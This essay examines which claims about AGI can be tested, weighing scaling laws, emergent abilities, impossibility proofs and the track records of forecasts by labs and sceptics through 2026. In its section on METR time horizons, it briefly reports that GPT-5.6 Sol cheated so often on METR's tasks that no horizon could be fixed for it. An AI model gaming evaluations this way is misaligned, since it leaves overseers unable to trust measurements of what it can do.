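A claim that something exists becomes testable when its holder adds limits. In the early 1920s, the claim that there was an element with atomic number 72 gave chemists no clue where to look. Niels Bohr's theory of the atom implied that the element would resemble zirconium, so Dirk Coster and George de Hevesy searched zirconium minerals. They found the element and named it hafnium in 1923. Finding nothing would have counted against Bohr's theory, even though the element might have existed somewhere else.

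The most effective limit to put on a claim about AGI is a date. "A system will pass this test by the end of 2030" is false if none has passed by then. Naming a method is less effective, because "Neural networks will reach AGI" remains open for as long as anyone can train a larger network. That claim also needs a limit on resources, such as a maximum amount of computation. A lab could then use that amount and find that its system fails the test. It might still blame a bug or poor data, but it would have to do so publicly.

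A prediction such as "AGI by 2027" can be shown false, but someone who sets a new date whenever the old one passes can keep predicting AGI indefinitely. If a forecaster gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving by 2030, the forecast isn't refuted whether or not AGI arrives by then. Only a long series of forecasts can count against the forecaster, if the events they rated at 70% happen, say, three times in ten.

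Some defenders reply that "AGI" is a description, and descriptions can't be true or false, so it is a mistake to call the concept unfalsifiable. They are right, but predictions about AGI can be tested only if people agree on what counts as AGI. Astronomers, for example, can test the claim that there is a habitable planet within ten light years only if they agree on what makes a planet habitable. There is no agreed test for AGI, so a forecast made in 2020 that it would arrive by the end of 2026 has neither succeeded nor failed.

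### The scaling law and how it could fail

The claim about methods has the most scientific content of the four, because researchers have measured what happens when they train larger models. Many of them hold some version of the scaling hypothesis, that ability grows with the computing power used in training. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish the weak scaling hypothesis, that a model's error falls predictably with scale, from the strong scaling hypothesis, that new cognitive abilities appear as the error falls. They argue that only the weak one is falsifiable.

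A language model learns by predicting the next word in a text. Engineers measure how badly it predicts with a number called the loss, and they calculate it on text that the model has not seen, so that memorising the training data does not help. When they plot the loss of many models against the computing power C that went into each, the points lie close to a curve:

L = aC^(−k)

The constants a and k come from fitting the curve to the data. Suppose that a model trained with one unit of computing power has a loss of 3.00 and that k is 0.1.

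| Computing power | Predicted loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.38 |
| 100 | 1.89 |
| 1,000 | 1.50 |

Each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the loss by about 21%, which corresponds to a scaling exponent k of about 0.1. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/k) times as much computing power, or about a thousand times as much. If k were 0.05, it would take about a million times as much.

The weak hypothesis can fail because the curve predicts the loss of a model that nobody has trained yet. If engineers fit it to the first three rows and the thousandfold model has a loss of 1.85 instead of 1.50, the curve has flattened, as many sceptics expect it to. Labs compare designs on small models and extrapolate, and they use a version of the law to decide how to divide a budget between a larger model and more data. If the law broke down, they could waste a very expensive training run.

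However, the hypothesis is easier to protect from refutation than Rushing and Gomez-Lavin suggest. They put k between 0.07 and 0.35 in one passage and between 0.1 and 0.35 in another. The range comes from a 2017 study by Hestness and colleagues on how error falls as training data grow. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found a k of about 0.05 for language models as computing power grows. If either range is taken literally, that result refutes the hypothesis, yet Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite it as support. A fair test requires fixing a value of k beforehand for the particular kind of model.

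There is a similar problem with the shape of the curve. Nobody can predict text perfectly, so some later versions of the law include a floor, E, below which the loss cannot fall:

L = E + aC^(−k)

With a floor of 1.00 and the same starting loss, the thousandfold model should reach about 2.00. A researcher who is free to choose the floor, E, after seeing the result can therefore explain a good deal of flattening. The weak hypothesis is falsifiable if its supporters publish all three constants before the large run, and much less so if they don't.

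Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the weak hypothesis "uninteresting" because most people care about prediction error only because they think lower error brings greater ability. The usual argument for that belief is what the two call the compression hypothesis. A model cannot predict unseen text well by memorising, so it has to find compact summaries of the patterns in its data, and the best summary may be something like a simulation of the world that produced the text. There is some evidence for this. A model trained on moves from the board game Othello formed an internal representation of the board, and that representation affected which moves it chose.

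### New abilities and the choice of metric

The strong hypothesis concerns emergent abilities, which *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines as abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have, so that nobody can predict them simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. Its examples include logical argument and understanding figures of speech. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin use two criteria for emergence, sharpness and unpredictability. Sharpness means that performance jumps from almost nothing to nearly its maximum, and unpredictability means that it is hard to tell when the jump will come.

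Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's argument follows from the second criterion. If abilities emerge unpredictably, the hypothesis does not specify which ability will appear or at what scale. When a new model lacks some ability, a supporter can say that the next model will have it, or that a different ability will appear instead. No model could therefore contradict the hypothesis, which they describe as "an empty check that yields no empirical cash". In Popper's terms, it is an existential claim that some unspecified ability will appear at some unspecified scale. They contrast this with cognitive science, where researchers start from abilities that people clearly have and test rival explanations of them.

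This is a sound objection to the promise that larger models will do new things. It does not apply to the claim that the jumps are unpredictable, because anyone can refute that claim by predicting them. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tried to show in 2023 that the jumps could be predicted. OpenAI's GPT models had seemed to gain the ability to do arithmetic suddenly at a certain size. When the researchers scored each answer by how many symbols would have to change to correct it, instead of by whether it was fully correct, the jump disappeared and the models improved smoothly. They also created apparent jumps in image models by choosing a suitable metric.

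A model that gets gradually better at single digits can appear to learn arithmetic all at once. Suppose an answer has ten digits and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99, the share of fully correct answers rises from 0.1% to 3%, 35% and 90%.

Du and colleagues argue that the metric doesn't fully explain the jumps. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they find that performance on a task starts to improve once a model's loss falls below a certain threshold. They therefore propose calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it appears suddenly on a right-or-wrong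 metric but gradually on a finer one.

That is partly a question of definition. Someone who needs the sum on an invoice can use only a fully correct answer, so the jump in usefulness is real even if the underlying progress is gradual. Gradual progress helps the labs on falsifiability, because it gives them a trend to extrapolate. The proposal by Du and colleagues can also be tested. If abilities depend on loss alone, a small model trained on a lot of text and a large model trained on less should have the same abilities whenever their losses match. Repeated differences in ability between such pairs would count against the proposal.

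### Would naming the abilities in advance help?

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend that AI researchers register their predictions before an experiment, as many social scientists do, and use several metrics. A lab might register two falsifiable predictions: a model trained with a stated amount of computation will complete 80% of a set of unseen bookkeeping tasks, and a model trained with a tenth as much will complete less than 40%.

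But if the forecast failed, the lab could abandon it and keep the strong hypothesis, since the hypothesis doesn't imply that bookkeeping should appear at that scale. The failure would count against the hypothesis only if the forecast followed from a theory of how loss relates to particular abilities, and no such theory exists in enough detail. A cruder test would be for the lab to name twenty abilities and the scale at which it expects each to appear, and for outside forecasters who only extend past trends to do the same. If the lab did no better than the outsiders, its hypothesis would have added nothing to what past trends already predict. This test is close to Lakatos's requirement that a programme predict what its rivals do not.

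Naming abilities in advance would also change the hypothesis, because abilities that labs could reliably predict would no longer be emergent by the criteria that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin use. Supporters of scaling should welcome this change, since a claim about what the next model will do is more useful than a claim that its abilities will be surprising.

The harder problem is whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin give the example of IQ tests, on which commentators reported scores of 150 for GPT-4 and 100 for Claude 3. An IQ score is informative about people only because those who do well on one kind of question tend to do well on the others. The models' results did not follow this pattern, so their scores did not mean what a person's would.

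Test scores can be misleading even when the tasks come from real work. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs from real software projects, after its staff audited 138 problems that a strong model had not consistently solved. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems, including checks that rejected correct solutions. They also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official answers from memory. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) use the audit to argue that high scores are poor evidence of ability. The leaked answers support that argument, but the faulty checks made models look worse than they were. A lab's forecast about this test could therefore have come true because models had memorised answers, or failed because the checks rejected correct ones.

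At least one claim about scaling could be shown false. *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) predicts that models trained to predict human writing will not develop "alien" abilities, meaning abilities unknown to humankind. The reasoning is that human speakers shaped language, so human abilities should be enough to understand it. A text-trained model with an ability that no person has would refute this. The prediction is harder to test now than in 2023 because developers also train models by trial and error on tasks, which might produce an alien ability.

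### Claims that AGI is impossible

Sceptics who say that AGI will never exist are in principle easier to refute than the labs, because a single AGI would prove them wrong, provided both sides agreed on what an AGI was. Landgrebe and Smith openly accept this. They call their thesis that no machine will ever achieve AGI "modal and universal", and they say that benchmark failures do not prove it.

Landgrebe and Smith base the thesis on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if one long run gives the same average as many parallel runs. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Across a large crowd, average wealth grows by 5% a round. But a typical player who keeps playing loses about 5% a round, because one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 0.9. Advice based only on the crowd's average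 would mislead that player. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human beings and their surroundings are also non-ergodic, so a machine will meet situations that come from a different distribution than its training data. They conclude that good performance in training doesn't guarantee good performance later.

But the absence of a guarantee does not prove failure. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists who say that the human brain copes with non-ergodic processes without preparation, so at least one physical system can do it. They answer that nobody could obtain the model needed to copy the brain, since an exact simulation would require the state of some 10²⁶ particles. That is a strong argument against copying a brain particle by particle, but a much weaker one against training a different system to do the same jobs, because engineers do not have to write down a model of the brain to do that.

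The dispute then depends on how trained systems handle unfamiliar material, and Landgrebe and Smith make a testable prediction about this. They expect tests with constantly renewed data to show that machines cannot cope with sequences of words and symbols that were absent from their training. Taken literally, this is already false. They themselves report that leading models solved roughly 23% of the tasks in a harder software test with unpublished code when it came out, a low score that still shows some ability to cope. GPT-6 Astra also helped to improve a result about prime numbers, and the improvement cannot have been in its training data. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics belongs to what they call "logic systems", which explicit equations can capture. They should then limit the prediction to other domains, such as long conversations, and say what score would count as coping.

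In *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, Bui (2025) makes the narrower claim that AGI cannot emerge from current neural networks "regardless of scale". This is the opposite of the labs' claim about methods, but it has a similar loophole. If a neural network with added memory passed an agreed test, a sceptic could say it was no longer a current neural network.

The most discussed attempt at a proof is by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to produce a human-like AI by machine learning. They let her draw as many examples as she likes of how people behave in different situations, without errors or bias, and use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented. They also assume that human thought is a form of computation, so that a suitable program exists.

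Her target is very low. For a situation s, let B be the set of possible behaviours and Bₛ the ones that a person might show. She needs a program A, no longer than some limit, that satisfies

P[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε

If five of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, random choice succeeds 5% of the time, and her program must beat that by a small margin ε. She only needs a non-negligible chance of finding such a program. Van Rooij and colleagues' result, which they call the Ingenia theorem, is that no method can do this in a feasible amount of time as the situations become more complex.

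The proof works by contradiction.

1. Suppose that a fast learning method M exists.
2. Take a puzzle known as Perfect-vs-Chance. Some source produces questions with yes-or-no answers, and either a short program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The puzzle is to say which. An earlier result by Shuichi Hirahara implies that no fast method can do so in general, given standard assumptions about which problems are hard.
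3. Give examples from the source to M, and test the program that M produces on fresh examples.
4. If the program beats chance, a perfect program exists. If repeated attempts do not beat chance, none does.
5. M has now solved a puzzle that no fast method can solve, so M cannot exist.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the error in the third step. Dr. Ingenia's method only had to learn from human behaviour, but the proof applies it to the puzzle's data, which can follow almost any pattern that a computer can generate quickly. The theorem therefore shows that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew. A method that cannot learn every pattern may still be able to learn human behaviour.

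Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out too much. If one replaces "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs, every step still works and implies that no machine can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, which machines have done since 2012. A similar substitution would imply that no machine can feasibly learn whether an image is brighter or darker than average grey. These tasks are learnable because their data have structure, and human behaviour has structure too, as when people's chess moves follow the rules of chess.

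To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that its particular structure is hard to learn. They would also have to account for some learning methods suiting some kinds of data, as certain networks suit images. Guerzhoy does not claim that AGI is feasible, and agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved it inevitable. The theorem also applies only to imitating people, and a machine could outperform people at most paid work while behaving quite unlike them.

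Van Rooij and colleagues also draw a conclusion that is harder to test. They say that present systems are at best "decoys", and that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not examined it critically enough. This would follow from their theorem if the theorem applied to real AI, but as a rule for interpreting evidence it turns every favourable result into a sign of poor testing, much as Adler's theory could explain any patient's behaviour. They could avoid this by naming in advance a test they would regard as rigorous.

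### "It only imitates"

Many sceptics accept that a system performs well but say that it only imitates understanding. This can be a prediction that its performance will break down when the task changes in a way that would not trouble someone who understood it. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) describes a case from research on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. In 2024, one group found that GPT-4 models matched or exceeded people on most tasks in a broad set of tests, and another found that performance dropped considerably when researchers reworded the problems to trip the models up. The sceptics' prediction did fairly well here, though it could have failed if performance had held up.

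The other meaning is that no behaviour would ever be enough. The philosopher John Searle argued for something like this in 1980 with his Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows a rule book to answer questions in Chinese. His answers are perfect, but Searle concludes that he understands none of them. On this view, a machine could do every job in the economy and still only imitate. The view may be correct, but it is compatible with anything a machine might do, so nobody can use it to predict what machines will fail to do. A sceptic who says "it only imitates, so it will never replace an accountant" has moved from the untestable meaning to the testable one, and needs separate evidence for the claim about accountants.

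### Sceptics who state what would refute them

Some researchers who doubt the current approach say what would change their minds, though it is difficult to state a refutation condition correctly. *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence* (Šprogar, 2025) proposes twelve requirements that any system with human-level general intelligence must satisfy, and a public test for each. For example, the system must start without knowledge of its environment, and the same inputs must always lead it to the same internal state. Šprogar says that a demonstrably non-intelligent system that met all twelve would refute the hypothesis.

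A non-intelligent system that met all the requirements would not refute the hypothesis, which is that they are necessary. Šprogar says explicitly that they are not sufficient. A generally intelligent system that failed one of the requirements would refute it, for instance one that used random numbers as it learned. But to recognise such a system, a judge would need the definition of intelligence that Šprogar says we lack.

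Bakshi, a lawyer in New Delhi, does better by making five predictions and giving a threshold for abandoning each. He lists 23 constraints on general intelligence, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics, and argues that progress on one does not bring progress on the others. The constraints include symbol grounding, which means connecting words to the things they stand for, and the ability to take part in institutions. If he is right, neither scaling alone nor any other single advance will produce AGI, though he does not say that AGI is impossible.

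| Bakshi's prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Progress on symbol grounding will not carry over to reasoning about causes | A correlation above 0.7 between the two, across at least ten families of leading models within twelve months |
| Learning from a culture and taking part in institutions will improve together more than either does with causal reasoning | Causal reasoning correlates just as strongly with cultural learning, across at least ten comparisons |
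| No single advance will bring proportional gains in both physical tasks and formal reasoning within one generation of models | One model improves on both by amounts within a factor of two, with no special tuning |
| Models trained with incentives for honest cooperation will coordinate better than comparable ones without them | No significant advantage over at least five evaluations |
| No single innovation will bring gains across several constraints | Significant gains on three constraints at two or more levels, which two independent groups have reviewed |

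The prediction about symbol grounding could easily fail, because strong models tend to do well on many tests at once and a correlation above 0.7 would not be surprising. The threshold for cooperation is unfair to Bakshi's own side, since five evaluations could easily miss a real but modest advantage.

Bakshi's conditions also leave supporters some room to dismiss unwelcome results. He allows later researchers to replace the benchmarks with others of "comparable difficulty", which is sensible because benchmarks become less useful over time, but someone has to decide which ones are comparable. He also warns that shared training data can produce misleading correlations, and wants to count only families of models that differ in the relevant respect. Unless someone lists those families in advance, a supporter could dismiss an unwelcome correlation by blaming shared training data.

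Bakshi's use of the ARC puzzles shows how this might happen. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored about 87.5% on the first version. On a harder version released in 2025, similar models scored between a few per cent and about 20%. Bakshi regards this as an example of his thesis, because the high score did not carry over. But GPT-6 Astra has since come close to a perfect score on the third version. If a high score on each version only shows that researchers need a harder one, no score can count against his thesis.

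The prediction about physical tasks and formal reasoning is more useful for the wider dispute, because people who believe that scale improves all abilities should expect the opposite result. Before the next model comes out, both sides could agree on a set of robot tasks, a set of logic problems and a way to compare the gains. The scores would then be evidence against one side's view.

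## Which predictions about AI progress came true

A successful forecast supports the view behind it only if rival views expected something else. Bayes' rule makes this exact. For two rival views H₁ and H₂ and an observed result E,

odds after = odds before × P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)

where P(E | H₁) is the probability that the first view gave to the result beforehand. If one view gives a result a probability of 0.8 and its rival gives it 0.1, success multiplies the odds in favour of the first view by 8. If they give it 0.95 and 0.9, success multiplies the odds by 1.06, which barely moves them. Failure counts too. In the first case it divides the odds by 4.5, since the chances of failure were 0.2 and 0.9. In the second it halves them, so a safe prediction can cost its author much more than it can earn.

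The rule requires probabilities from both sides, and people rarely write them down. The AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano did so in 2021, when they disagreed about whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance above 16% and Christiano put it below 8%. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind system scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the gold cutoff. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists this as a hit for Yudkowsky. The result favoured his view by a factor of at least two, but he had not said that a gold medal was likely.

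### The labs' forecasts

OpenAI's most exact successful forecast was of GPT-4's loss. According to its 2023 technical report on the model, staff fitted a scaling law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. They made the forecast shortly after training began, without looking at partial results, and it was very accurate. They also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, and were nearly as accurate, except that the model did worse than predicted on the easiest ones. Any prediction that the loss curve would flatten over that range of computing power was wrong. But OpenAI published the forecast and the outcome together, so outsiders had to trust its account of which came first, and it might not have published a failed forecast.

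The labs' public forecasts about the economy have a worse record. In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as missed. That autumn Amodei said it had come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. This is possible, because the forecast did not specify whose code. Most listeners would have taken it to mean programmers in general, and on that reading it failed.

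Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. The ledger also lists this prediction as missed, although strictly speaking no outcome could have refuted it, because Altman wrote "may." For the same reason, it deserves no credit for being cautious and would have deserved little if it had come true.

OpenAI's prediction of an "automated research intern" is a better test because it had a date. The Information reported in 2025 that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expected AI that could do research at an intern's level by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had met the first goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction,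 including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company used an AI classifier to measure success and left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. It found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

In November the company published a follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), with estimates of how often agents succeed without any help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the figures were as follows:

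| Task | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Work that would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Work that would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | not given | 79% (August–October) |
| Writing code that runs models for users | not given | 25% (August–October) |

OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so the increase does not measure ability alone. The agents are also expensive. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users.

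It is unclear whether the intern forecast came true. OpenAI set the date a year ahead and the systems improved a great deal, which a believer in an imminent plateau would not have expected. But OpenAI was the forecaster, the developer and the judge, and it did not say in advance what share of tasks an intern should complete. Someone who completes a third of day-long tasks alone might or might not be a good intern. OpenAI's goal for March 2028 is an automated researcher that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment. This forecast will have the same weaknesses unless the company first publishes a success rate and a task length and names an outside judge.

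Anthropic's main forecast, which it gave the US government in March 2025, was that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the requirements. The system must exceed the most capable humans at a wide range of tasks and work alone for weeks like a smart employee, and the resources used to train it must be enough to run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. As of December 2026, the forecast looks likely to fail at least on breadth, because models seem to fall short on tasks that call for judgement.

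### The sceptics' forecasts

Gary Marcus's March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* argued that larger networks would remain unreliable and that AI needed to combine them with the explicit symbols and rules of older AI research. If "wall" meant that progress would soon stall, GPT-4 proved him wrong within about a year. He can fairly reply that he was writing about reliability, since language models kept inventing facts long after 2022. But the essay gave no date or threshold, so readers can pick whichever meaning suits them. Marcus later made more precise forecasts. *2025 in AI predictions* records his claim that no single system would solve more than four of ten listed tasks by the end of 2025, so a system that solved five by then would have proved him wrong.

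Yann LeCun, who was for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, gave an example that people could check. He said in January 2022 that if you push a table, an object on it moves too, that no text explains this, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would therefore never learn it. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within a year or so. He also offered a mathematical argument. If a model has a chance e of going wrong at each word, and nothing brings it back, the chance that an answer of n words is right is

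P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of error at each word, a 1,000-word answer is entirely correct 37% of the time and a 10,000-word answer almost never. The algebra is correct, but it assumes that models cannot notice and repair their mistakes. That is false for at least some kinds of work, since models now finish software projects that involve far more than 10,000 words of reasoning and code. It is too early to judge LeCun's forecast that human-level AI is years away, perhaps a decade.

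Many researchers shared these doubts. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This figure measures opinion, though critics often cite it as a finding about AI. The question set no deadline and no test for AGI, and "current approaches" could mean larger pretraining runs or everything the labs were doing by then. Nothing since 2025 has shown whether the majority was right.

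The ARC-AGI puzzles gave sceptics a much better test. Chollet designed them to be easy for people and hard for systems that rely on memory. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. The third version is a set of small games without instructions.

| Version | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
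| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 0% for GPT-3 in 2020, 5% for GPT-4o in 2024 | About 87.5% for o3, December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | About 3% for o3 | More than 50% for GPT-5.2, December 2025 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Below 1% for leading models | Close to 100% for GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |

For about five years the first row favoured the sceptics, because models grew enormously but hardly improved at the puzzles. When o3 succeeded in December 2024, Chollet said that it might score under 30% on the next version. He was right, as the public release of o3 scored about 3%. He also called o3 a genuine breakthrough, as a sceptic with a falsifiable view should. Since then, sceptics have done badly on timing, because the third version stayed hard for models for only about six months. Some of the gain came from the software around the model. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 did better on ARC-AGI-3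 when two settings let it keep its earlier reasoning and compress its notes.

### The Marcus–Brundage bet

Marcus is also a party to one of the few forecasts with money attached. On 30 December 2024 he and Brundage agreed on the ten tasks mentioned above, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. Marcus and Brundage chose tasks that involve no physical action:

- follow a new film, and summarise it without inventing anything
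- do the same with a new novel
- write obituaries of *New York Times* quality without invented facts
- master almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs that cite only real cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert
- write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction
- write Oscar-calibre screenplays
- make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries
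- translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

A panel of judges that both men agree on decides who wins. The judges may allow roughly a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task, and some tailoring, but not ten completely separate systems. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. At those odds, Brundage's side is worth taking only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. Marcus's acceptance is much weaker evidence of confidence, since he needs only a 9% chance. Both have promised to donate their sums whoever wins, so the loser gives up the choice of charity and some reputation.

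The bet is open until the end of 2027. Brundage can still win if AI fails at two of the tasks, so he needs it to succeed at one or more of the books, the screenplays and the discoveries, even if it does everything else. The mathematical results of 2026 help him most with the discoveries, though the judges would have to decide whether a theorem counts as science. The results also help with translating proofs, where the amended terms require AI to succeed on all 20 papers. Whether the films, novels and obituaries are within reach depends on how the judges use their broad discretion to interpret words such as "reliably".

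### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the measurements that both sides cite most. It pays skilled people to do software tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it fits a logistic curve to the results. With time on a logarithmic scale, the curve is

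P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The number h is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. It is a measure of difficulty in human hours. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish in minutes, and it may fail some two-hour tasks every time.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR extrapolated the trend in this measure and predicted that within five years AI would automate many software tasks that take people a month, if its results carried over to real work. The horizon had been doubling about every seven months. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR published its newest figures in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities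 are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the leading models can now do tasks of about a work week and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. That is roughly a tenfold increase each year, compared with threefold at the seven-month rate. Month-long tasks are about two doublings away, so on METR's own tasks the forecast could come true in 2027 instead of 2030.

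Forecasters who work closely with these data have recently guessed too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the time horizon at the end of the year, and an 80% chance that it would be under about 40 hours. By March, a model had already reached about 12 hours, as she described in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Another group measured the time horizon of models that don't write out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that the group's earlier median prediction was that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and estimates that Astra's was probably 15 to 40 minutes in 2026.

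The exact horizons are less reliable than the trend. Before METR added longer tasks, only 5 of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that in June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR could not settle on a horizon for it. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 if the cheating runs were left out, and over 270 if cheating counted as success. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis to include uncertainty about how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon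 from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The more serious objection is that METR's tasks are cleaner than real jobs, because they are self-contained and most have answers that a program can grade. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), Ramez Naam, an author and investor, compares such measurements with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He calculates that at 80% reliability the extrapolated horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. Faisal puts the internal horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. The gap is hard to dismiss, but Naam's method probably exaggerates it, because researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could do. If 15% of requests are like that, an agent must complete 94% of the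 others to reach 80% overall.

Other evidence from inside a lab points to faster progress. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the main finding of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is that capabilities have recently advanced at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also found that AI's own contribution probably accounts for most of the increase. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that some economists were wrong to think a shortage of computing power for experiments would cancel out the benefit of extra AI labour. Such a shortage could still matter later. METR, a nonprofit, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it.

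Verdicts on long scenarios depend heavily on which of these measures a judge uses. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, described a rapid rise to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project, which produced it, estimated in February 2026 that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Mowshowitz reads the Anthropic assessment as showing events several months ahead of the scenario, while by Naam's figures real work is more than a hundredfold behind it. The three differ without any of them misreporting, because they compare different parts of the scenario with different data.

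### The theorems of 2026

OpenAI's internal model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. The locations of those zeros control how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Both problems are among the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000.

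On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The result concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large table quickly, but VP ≠ VNP means that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. Researchers had been trying to prove this since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step.

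*2025 in AI predictions* records that Aidan McLau, who follows the field closely, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. He was wrong, but the first solution came only about nine months after the deadline. In an October 2024 essay, Amodei described a "powerful AI" that could prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels, and said it could come as early as 2026. AI did prove unsolved theorems that year, but he had predicted a single system with both abilities, and the word "could" again makes the forecast hard to prove wrong. Altman said Astra would invent things, but he said so days before its launch, when he had presumably seen the results.

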